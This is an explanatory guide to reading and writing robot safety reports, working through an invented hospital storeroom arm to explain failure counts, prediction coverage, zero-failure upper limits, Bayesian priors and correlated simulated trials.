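# Reading and writing robot safety reports: zero observed failures, prediction coverage, task completion and physical incidents

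## What each of the four numbers counts

A robot safety report describes how a robot behaved in tests or in use, and the danger it poses to people and property nearby. Manufacturers write these reports for customers and regulators, and researchers write shorter ones when they publish results on a new robot. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual safeguard in factories, where the robot stops when a person steps into a marked zone around it. Many newer robots work among people and run on a learned policy, a program trained on examples to turn camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers can rarely prove in advance what such a policy will do, so most of the evidence about it comes from running the robot and counting the outcomes.

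Robot safety reports commonly give four counts, often in one table: safety failures in simulation, predictions that held, tasks completed, and people injured or objects damaged. These measure different things, so a robot can do well on any one of them and badly on another.

In an invented example, a mobile robot arm fetches supplies in a hospital storeroom. Its developers gave it 1,000 fetch orders in a simulated copy of the storeroom, with simulated staff walking about. The arm collided with nothing in any run, and it delivered the item within the time limit in 870 of them. The arm also predicts the region of the floor where a person will be one second later. The developers tested this on recordings of real staff, and the person was inside the region in 4,750 of 5,000 predictions. They then ran the physical arm in the real storeroom for 40 hours, and it hurt nobody and broke nothing.

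| Number | Event counted | Denominator | Source of the data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure count: 0 | A trial with a collision | 1,000 trials | Simulator | How often does the arm do something unsafe in the simulated situations? |
| Prediction coverage: 95% | The person is inside the predicted region | 5,000 predictions | Logged data (recordings) | How often is the arm right about where people will be? |
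| Task completion rate: 87% | The item arrives within the time limit | 1,000 trials | Simulator | How often does the arm do its job? |
| Physical incidents: 0 | A contact, injury or damage serious enough to report | 40 hours | Real robot | What harm has the arm done so far? |

### Events, denominators and sources of data

A trial, also called an episode or a rollout, is one run of the robot, simulated or real, with a start, an end and a recorded outcome. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that an episode of 1,000 control steps still counts as one trial. The choice of which runs to count can change the success rate. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), a test of robot manipulation on 200 simulated scenes, five scenes registered as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything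 meaningful. A policy that did nothing would therefore have scored 2.5%. The researchers dropped those five scenes and calculated the success rate over the remaining 195.

The observed failure count is the number of trials that met the report's written definition of a safety failure, so it depends heavily on that definition. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts contact with furniture only above 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, so it would not count a 150-newton shove against a shelf. It counts a disturbed bystander object only once the object has moved more than 5 millimetres. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026), which studies robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings, counts any forward step that the simulator cut short at the edge of the free floor, however gentle the touch.

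The count of physical incidents also depends on how collisions are detected. Pham and colleagues compared their collision flag with a cruder rule, common in the field, that infers a collision only when the robot fails to move. For one navigation program, their flag recorded contact in 41.7% of successful trials and the cruder rule in 6.4%, with no change in the robot's driving.

Success also needs a careful definition, because observers can disagree about it. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them considered it a failure and one considered it a success. A completion rate also depends on whether the robot is allowed to try again or get help. Gao and colleagues note that 90% with retries is not the same result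 as 90% at the first attempt.

Prediction coverage is the share of cases in which the true outcome fell inside the region the robot predicted. A case outside the region is a prediction miss, whether or not harm followed. The denominator is the number of predictions, which grows quickly. Thumm and colleagues' cameras deliver 25 frames a second. At that rate, with one prediction per frame, the storeroom arm's 5,000 predictions would amount to 200 seconds of watching one person.

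Physical incidents happen in the real world, and a report should divide them by exposure, the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened, measured in trials, hours or miles. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists collisions both per episode and per metre travelled. The two rates can lead to different conclusions because a robot on longer routes has more chances per episode to hit something. A count without exposure is almost impossible to interpret. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposed set of pass marks for robots before deployment, requires a grasp success rate of at least 0.92, a drop rate of at most 0.03 and a collision count of zero. The first two are shares of all trials, but the collision mark is a bare count, so running fewer trials makes it easier to pass.

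The source of the data limits what we can learn from a count. Recordings are easy to reuse, but the people in them were walking without the arm in the room, so the recordings can't show how anyone reacts to it. In a simulator, the arm's actions have consequences, but only those included in the simulator's model of physics and people. Tests on the real robot involve real contact, but they are slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues treat these as separate settings for collecting evidence and warn against reading a score from one as though it came from another.

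### Four robots with one good number and one bad

If the storeroom arm stood still for 1,000 trials, it would record 0 collisions and finish 0 tasks. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on simulated household tasks, with an automatic monitor for safety violations. Used off the shelf, the policies finished at most 1.8% of the tasks, yet 78–83% of their trials were free of violations. In between half and four-fifths of those violation-free trials, the arm never touched a relevant object. When it did touch one, it broke a safety rule in 30–54% of trials.

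Further training made the policies more active. One policy, SmolVLA, went from violations in 16.8% of trials to 37.3% because it engaged far more often, even though its violation rate among engaged trials fell. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors, the chance that the robot engages and the chance of a violation once it has.

An active robot can also have no collisions while completing few tasks. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran three policies on a real two-armed robot that had to flip and serve a pancake. One policy had no collisions in 23 runs but succeeded in only 4. It flipped the pancake every time but mostly failed at picking it up afterwards. Another policy collided in 2 of 17 runs and succeeded in 11.

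If the arm finishes 990 of 1,000 tasks by dragging its shoulder along the shelving, it has an excellent completion rate but a terrible failure count. Many simulators make this easy to miss. In the standard setting that Pham and colleagues examined, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and keeps going. Across six navigation programs, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful trials included at least one contact, and the program with the highest success rate also had the highest share. When the researchers turned sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. These figures don't measure harm, because the flag they used records only whether contact occurred, not its force or any damage.

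The obstacle-avoidance study *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Its simulated arm can reach the goal by passing straight through a pillar, so success stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes. Because of such results, a report also needs a separate count of clean successes, which are trials that reached the goal without any recorded safety failure. That count is not enough alone either, because, as *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, a low one may mean that the robot seldom reaches the goal or that it gets there after hitting things.

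Prediction coverage can mislead in both directions because it counts every miss equally. If the arm's predictor is right in 4,000 of 5,000 cases, coverage is only 80%, but nobody is in danger if all 1,000 misses concern people at the far end of the room. A predictor with 99% coverage would be much worse if its 50 misses were the 50 times somebody stepped in front of the arm. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) likewise notes that an error about a road user who is veering away from a vehicle hardly matters, while a similar error about one crossing the vehicle's path can be catastrophic.

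Thumm and colleagues count a prediction failure when any joint of the person's body leaves its predicted region. A dangerous failure requires the robot to touch the person during a movement that the safety check had passed as safe. They found 436 prediction failures in recorded human motion and replayed such failures in simulation, with the person at random positions around the robot. Of 265 billion placements, 4 produced a dangerous failure. That fraction depends on where the person was placed, which was mostly well away from the arm.

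Flights with similar prediction errors can also have different collision rates. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for drones, compared two groups of flights around obstacles. The average error of the predicted flight path was similar in both groups. The drones hit the obstacle in 37.2% of cases in the group where the errors reduced the clearance to the obstacle, and in 13.1% of cases in the group where the errors increased it.

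The last robot is the storeroom arm with a loose gripper that drops heavy boxes, injuring somebody on average once in 200 working hours. A hospital that ran it for 2,000 hours a year could expect ten injuries. Over a 40-hour test, the arm has about an 82% chance of injuring nobody, in which case its report would show 0 incidents, the same as the report on a harmless machine. In the simulator, which can easily run for many more hours, the same defect might appear as 30 failures in 1,000 trials, provided the failure definition includes dropped boxes. Gao and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, so the loose gripper is a hazard from the start of the test, whether or not it injures anyone.

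Hardware results often come without an exposure figure. Thumm and colleagues write that in all tested instances their real robot stopped before the person could reach it. They don't report the number of instances or hours, so a reader cannot calculate a failure rate.

### Observed shares and the probabilities behind them

The 870 finished tasks describe 1,000 past runs, but someone deciding whether to buy the arm cares about future runs. To predict those, statisticians assume a fixed but unknown probability of success. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, treats each rollout as an independent trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and estimates *p* from the observed share, *s* successes out of *n*. If the arm's true *p* were exactly 0.87, a second batch of 1,000 trials would probably not give exactly 870 successes again, and anything from about 850 to 890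 would be ordinary. With only 20 trials, the success rate varies far more. For a robot that succeeds half the time, Gao and colleagues put the 95% margin at about 22 percentage points either way, so the difference between an observed 60% and an observed 70% may be noise.

Zero is an observed failure rate, and the true failure probability may be higher. An arm that collides in one trial out of 2,000, on average, has a 61% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a collision. The storeroom arm's 0 failures in 1,000 trials therefore cannot show that its failure probability is zero. They can only put an upper limit on it, which is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials with no failure.

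Such a ceiling, called the upper confidence limit, has a confidence level, usually 95%. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that if someone samples the same population many times and computes an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. If 100 laboratories each tested their own robot and computed a 95% ceiling on its failure probability, the true probability would be below the ceiling in about 95 of them. In the other five or so it would be above the ceiling, and those laboratories could not tell this from their data.

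The 95% is thus a property of the method. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from the interval it produces, which is fixed and either contains the true value or does not. Saying that a particular ceiling has a 95% chance of being correct is a common mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of this sort in every population studied, including people with long experience. Calculating a probability for *p* itself requires a prior, an assumption about which values were plausible before the first trial. *Memory Without Curation* uses a prior that treats every value of *p* as equally likely. With 1,000 trials, the two approaches give nearly the same figures, so the error is more often in the wording than in the figure.

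Broken assumptions are a bigger problem. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress that the 95% holds only in valid applications, and they include how researchers chose which results to present among the assumptions. If a developer runs three batches of 1,000 trials and publishes only the one without a collision, the 95% limit calculated from that batch doesn't really have 95% confidence.

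Readers of the storeroom arm's report could also confuse its prediction coverage with its confidence level, because both are 95% and statisticians call the confidence level a coverage probability. The prediction coverage is a share that the developers observed in 5,000 recorded cases, while the confidence level is one they choose before they calculate. They could, for example, compute a 99% limit for a predictor whose coverage is 80%.

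## Putting a limit on the failure rate when no failure was seen

The storeroom arm had no collisions in 1,000 simulated trials. Suppose the trials were independent and the arm had the same probability *p* of colliding in each. It would avoid a collision in one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and in all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of no collisions in 1,000 trials is 37% if *p* is 0.1% but only about 1 in 23,000 if *p* is 1%, so a reader could reasonably reject the higher value.

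The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 trials this is 0.299%. Logarithms give a shortcut. The first equation becomes *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small *p* the term ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The limit is therefore about 2.996/*n*, which statisticians round to 3/*n* and call the rule of three. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, also call it Hanley's Rule and give it for 30 trials or more. The name comes from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

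| Trials, all without failure | Exact 95% limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.03% |

Someone planning a test can solve the same equation for *n*, the number of trials needed. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials with no failures.

| Claim to support | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
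|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| At most 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the true collision rate were at the 0.3% limit, an arm doing 200 tasks a day would average 0.6 collisions a day, or about 150 in a year of 250 working days. It would have a 45% chance of at least one collision on any given day. To support a claim of at most one collision a year, the developers would need nearly 150,000 trials without a collision. All these figures assume independent trials, and 1,000 runs in a few near-identical room layouts provide less information than 1,000 independent trials.

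The arm's true failure rate may be much lower than 0.3%, which is only an upper limit. Quigley and Revie consider this limit far too pessimistic as a best estimate and propose 1/(2.5*n*) instead, which gives 0.04% for the storeroom arm. A report that uses a single figure in a cost or risk calculation should therefore state whether it is an upper limit or a best estimate.

### Hours and miles

Physical tests often don't divide naturally into trials and are measured in hours of operation or miles of driving instead. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how to convert a failure probability per input into a failure rate per hour. If a program handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, it fails at least once in *t* hours with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*). When *p* is small, this is approximately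 1 − e^(−*Kpt*). The product *Kp* is the failure rate per hour, usually written λ.

The Poisson model assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The chance of no failure in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), and setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on λ of about 3/*T*. The storeroom arm ran for 40 hours without an incident, so the limit on its incident rate is 0.075 an hour, or one every 13 hours. At that rate, it would have 150 incidents in a working year of 2,000 hours. The arm with the loose gripper injured somebody once in 200 hours on average, which is one-fifteenth of this limit. Ruling out an injury rate that high would take about 600 hours without an injury.

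### Limits after one or more failures

The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published a general formula in 1934. If *k* of *n* trials fail, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* trials fail. With *k* = 0, only the first term remains, and the formula reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For other values of *k*, a spreadsheet can find the limit as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. When failures are rare, the limit is about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. One collision in the storeroom arm's 1,000 trials would have raised its limit from 0.30% to 0.47%, and two to 0.63%. The same numerators work for hours and miles, so one incident in 40 hours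 gives a limit of 4.7/40, or 0.12 incidents an hour.

A common textbook method for calculating an upper limit works badly when no failure was seen. It takes the observed failure rate, *p̂*, and adds a margin proportional to the square root of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. With no failures, *p̂* and the margin are both zero, so the upper limit is 0%, however few trials there were.

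Quigley and Revie object to choosing a special method only after seeing zero failures. A confidence level describes how a procedure performs over all possible results, so it means little for a procedure used only when the count is zero. Developers can avoid this problem by committing to the Clopper-Pearson formula before the test and using it whatever the count is.

Many software packages calculate a two-sided 95% interval, which has a lower and an upper limit and allows a 2.5% error on each side. After zero failures the lower limit is 0, so there can be no error on that side. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) points out that the interval is then wider than necessary. Its upper limit is about 3.7/*n*, or 0.37% for 1,000 trials, and has 97.5% confidence. Two reports on the same 1,000 failure-free trials could therefore give 0.30% and 0.37% and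 both call the figure a 95% limit. Only the upper limit matters for a safety claim, so the one-sided limit is the natural choice.

### Clopper-Pearson limits in robotics

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) applied these limits to robot policies in simulation. They treat the simulator as a complicated random number generator that produces one pass or fail per run. The formula doesn't depend on the number of joints or the complexity of the contacts, so it works for any robot. It requires independent runs and a simulator that exactly matches reality, and they acknowledge that these assumptions never hold exactly.

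They checked the method on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep its body at a safe height. They calculated an upper limit on the failure rate, at 80% confidence, from each of 1,000 batches of 100 runs. At least 80% of these limits were above the failure rate in 10,000 separate runs, as the theory predicts. They also turned the limit into an acceptance test. If a buyer accepts a robot only when its 95% limit is below some threshold, a robot whose true failure probability is above that threshold has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

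*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is an acceptance test of this kind, for buyers who can run a vendor's policy but can't see inside it. A trial fails if the robot misses its goal or if its total unsafe behaviour over the trial exceeds a set threshold. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials for each policy at each noise level and accepted a policy only if the upper limit on its failure probability was at most 5%. Without noise, 2 of the 12 policies passed. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of trials, but they rejected it because its upper limit was 5.10%.

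One policy for a simulated four-legged robot never exceeded the safety budget in its 10,000 noise-free trials, and GS and colleagues give 0.0004 as the upper limit on its failure rate. They work at 90% confidence, where the limit after zero failures in *n* trials is about 2.3/*n*, or 0.00023. However, they wanted the limits for nine noise settings to all hold at once, so they divided the 10% error among the nine (the Bonferroni correction). That raises the limit to 0.00045, which they rounded down, although an upper limit should be rounded up.

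Whether the count of failures is zero also depends on the cost budget. When small worst-case disturbances were added, the same policy had an average upper limit of 3.2% on the combined rate of missed goals and safety violations with a budget of 100. That average rose to about 80% when the budget was 25, the cost limit used in the policy's training.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to a robot's perception. The method uses labelled data to estimate how often the robot misreads each situation, then blocks any action that could be unsafe at some error rate within the intervals.

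### Stopping, restarting and choosing a version

The developers can change the limit without changing the robot, most visibly by choosing a different confidence level. In *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the storeroom arm's limit would be 0.07% instead of 0.30%, but such a limit is too low about half the time. Readers therefore can't compare limits without knowing their confidence levels.

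The formulas also assume that evaluators fixed the number of trials in advance. GS and colleagues suggest that evaluators could save effort by adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. By their calculation, a robot meets the 5% mark at 90% confidence with no failures in 45 trials, one failure in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. A robot that truly fails 5% of the time has a 10% chance of passing at the first of these points, which is the error rate that 90% confidence allows. If evaluators check at all four points and stop as soon as the robot passes, its chance of passing rises to about 20%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of trials, or by planning the four checks in advance and using 97.5% confidence at each, which keeps the total error rate to at most 10%.

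Restarting the count after a repair can be more misleading. Suppose the storeroom arm's true collision probability is 0.3% per trial and the developers' repairs have no effect. After each collision they change something, discard the earlier trials and start again, until they have 1,000 trials in a row without a collision. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so they will eventually succeed, on average after about 6,400 trials and 19 collisions. If they publish only the last 1,000 trials, their report will look exactly like that of a team that ran 1,000 trials once and saw no collision.

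Some repairs work, but a clean record from before a repair doesn't automatically apply to the new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, with no bound on how much worse it makes the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that changing even one line of code or one parameter of a neural network invalidates any claim based on past safe hours. That is probably too strict for a change to a status light, but a retrained policy is in effect a new robot. A report should list every version tested, with its trials and failures, and calculate the final version's limit from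 that version's trials alone.

Testing many versions and reporting the best one causes the same problem. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own batch of simulated runs. The policy with the lowest limit is no better than the others, but its limit will look impressive because it comes from the luckiest batch. If a developer tests 20 versions of the storeroom arm for 1,000 trials each, and all have a true collision probability of 0.3%, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no collisions.

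In the worst case, the confidence in the lowest of *m* limits falls from 1 − δ to (1 − δ)^*m*, where δ is the error allowed for one limit. For 20 limits at 95%, that leaves 36%. Vincent and colleagues restore the 95% by calculating each limit with a smaller error, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*m*). For 20 versions this error is about 0.26%, and the limit after *n* trials without a failure becomes 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The developer could therefore test 20 versions and still claim a limit of 0.3% for the best one by running about 2,000 trials of each instead of 1,000. Readers can make this correction only if the report gives the number of versions tested.

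### Rates too low to show by testing

Limiting the estimated failure rate to at most one per million hours requires about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 100 would take nearly three and a half years.

Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation of this kind. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without killing anyone. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their death rate was 230 per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

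The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. If deaths do occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 of them. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. More frequent events can be studied over far fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support a claim of matching their injury rate.

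In the exchange that Chambers joined, Derek Jones objected to the choice of only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were considering what a company can show before anyone allows its cars onto the roads in large numbers. Jones's arithmetic is right, but 100,000 cars would be on the road only after that decision, so it applies to monitoring a fleet already in use.

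Aviation faced the problem much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the figure isn't absurd. But supporting such a low rate with the rule of three would take 3 billion failure-free hours. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

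Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could reach such rates by testing and repairing a program and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target. Finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

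According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Simulation avoids part of the problem because it can run faster than real time. A thousand simulated robots, each running at ten times real speed, would complete 3 million hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They add that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others often credit them with one. They argue that, with enough simulated hours, the main doubt shifts from the number of trials to whether the test setup is trustworthy,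 including the program that decides whether each run counts as a failure.

### Using evidence from before the test

The calculations so far use no knowledge of the robot from before the first trial. Bayesian methods include that knowledge, expressed as a prior, and then update it with the trial results.

With a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* as equally likely, the 95% limit after *n* clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). This is the frequentist formula with one extra trial. Breitung and Maes favour this prior because, among the methods they compare, it gives the shortest intervals on average while keeping the average coverage right. Quigley and Revie consider it doubtful for rare events. Taken literally, the prior means that before the test the developers thought there was a 50% chance that the storeroom arm would collide in more than half its trials.

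Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 1. After *n* trials with no failures, it gives a 95% limit of about 1.9/*n*, or 0.19% for the storeroom arm. The drop from 0.30% comes entirely from the prior, since the trials are the same. A report that uses the lower figure should name the prior and explain why it suits the robot.

Littlewood and Strigini show with a Bayesian argument that someone who starts with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without one. More generally, after *t*₀ failure-free hours, the chance of a further *t* hours without a failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After its 40 failure-free hours, the storeroom arm would have a 2% chance of getting through a 2,000-hour year without an incident.

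Developers usually know something useful, though rarely enough to justify a complete prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed what they call conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of prior belief. Suppose the storeroom arm's developers are 90% sure, before any trials, that its collision probability is at most 0.01%, and they want to be 95% sure that it is at most 0.1%. Many priors fit their statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. For a test with no collisions, that prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%, because an arm that only just misses the target is harder to detect than one that misses it by more.

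The developers start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good value and need 19 to 1. Each clean trial is slightly more likely with a good arm than with a bad one, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.0009. Reaching 19 to 1 takes 830 clean trials. If the developers had started only 10% sure that the arm was good, the odds would have been 1 to 9 and they would have needed 5,710 clean trials.

| Method | Assumption about *p* before the test | Clean trials needed to support 0.1% at 95% |
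|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, one-sided | None | 2,995 |
| Uniform prior | Every value is equally likely | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys prior | Values near 0 and 1 are more plausible | About 1,920 |
| Conservative Bayesian, strong belief | 90% sure that *p* is at most 0.01% | 830 |
| Conservative Bayesian, weak belief | 10% sure that *p* is at most 0.01% | 5,710 |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If a company is 90% sure beforehand that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10% sure beforehand, it needs 476 million. With this method, no number of miles without a death can support a stricter safety claim than the one the company started with.

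The saving is therefore justified only as far as the evidence supports that belief. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that when the target is far beyond the length of the test, nearly all the final confidence comes from the prior. In their example, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, so the engineer essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a company might base its belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They also suggest using simulation. The storeroom arm's 1,000 clean trials could then count towards the case for the real arm, but only to the extent that the simulated storeroom resembles the real one.

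## Checking whether the simulated trials stand for the real robot

The storeroom arm's limit of 0.30% describes a simulated arm. It applies to the real one only if the 1,000 trials were independent, the simulated orders resembled the ones staff will place, and the simulator reproduced whatever would make the real arm collide. A reader can't tell from a count of zero whether these conditions hold, and has to check them elsewhere in the report.

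### Repeated scenes

Suppose the developers built 20 scenes, each with its own shelf layout and staff movements, and ran the arm 50 times in each. If the simulator and the policy involve no randomness, all 50 runs of a scene are identical, so the developers have only 20 distinct trials. If none of the 20 fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%.

Usually there is some randomness, so the repeats add some information. The amount depends on the within-scene correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if trials from the same scene are no more alike than trials from different scenes, and 1 if all trials in a scene end the same way. Statisticians use it to calculate a design effect, where *m* is the number of trials per scene and *n* is the total:

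design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would give as much information as the correlated ones. With 50 trials per scene and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 trials therefore have an effective sample size of about 170, and the limit is about 1.8%.

| Within-scene correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% limit after no failures |
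|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 671 | 0.45% |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 13.9% |

Extra repeats soon stop helping. With 20 scenes and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200, however many times the developers repeat each scene. New scenes help much more. If the developers spread the same 1,000 trials over 200 scenes, the effective sample size would be 714 and the limit 0.42%.

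Repeated trials are still useful for claims about a single scene or task. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot arms, uses 10 trials per task. Its developers consider this enough for an overall score, because the effective sample size grows with the number of tasks. They recommend at least 100 trials for claims about a single task, where the margin of error with 10 trials can be 30 percentage points either way.

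The limits in the table are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of a count, so using it in a formula for independent trials is only a rough guide. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which studies tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models, where many prompts are variants of one template. A beta-binomial model is better because it gives each scene its own failure probability. For the 20 scenes with a correlation of 0.1, it gives a limit of about 0.9%, which is half the rough figure but still nearly three times 0.30%.

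If no trials failed, developers can't estimate the correlation from failures. They could estimate it from something that varied, such as the smallest distance between the arm and a person in each trial, although collisions may be more or less correlated than distances. Otherwise they should choose a cautious value and state it.

When some trials fail, resampling can give an interval without an estimate of ρ. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) evaluates models that predict how a filmed scene will continue, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos. To calculate an interval, the researchers drew 704 videos at random with replacement, kept all the trials from each video together, and repeated this 10,000 times. The method is useless when no trials fail, because every redrawn sample also contains zero failures.

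Trials can also be related for reasons other than the scene, such as the shared operators and continuous operation that Gao and colleagues mention. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for factory work, the scene isn't reset between jobs, so a part dropped in one job can get in the way of the next. A shift of 100 such jobs therefore provides less evidence than 100 separate trials.

To check whether the trials are independent, a reader needs the number of distinct scenes, the number of repeats in each, and whether each repeat used a new random seed. Many papers don't even give the total number of trials. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, Abuelsamen (2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers state how many trials a reported rate is based on.

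Some reports also mix their units. Kaur cites a document on Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 that reports harmful answers for 4 of 328 prompts. The developers had sampled five answers per prompt, so a reader can't tell what share of the answers were harmful. A robot report has the same problem if it counts failures by scene and trials by run.

### The mix of situations

The test distribution is the mix of situations from which the trials were drawn. Suppose the storeroom has two types of order. In quiet orders, nobody is near the shelf, and the arm collides in 0.01% of them. In crowded orders, somebody else is reaching into the shelf, and the arm collides in 2% of them. The overall collision probability is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each type of order occurs.

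| Mix | Calculation | Overall collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: 99% quiet, 1% crowded | 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% | 0.03% |
| Hospital: 80% quiet, 20% crowded | 0.80 × 0.01% + 0.20 × 2% | 0.41% |

The same arm collides nearly 14 times as often in the hospital as in the simulator, where it has a 74% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a collision. If it did so, the developers' limit of 0.30% would be correct for the simulated mix but too low for the hospital.

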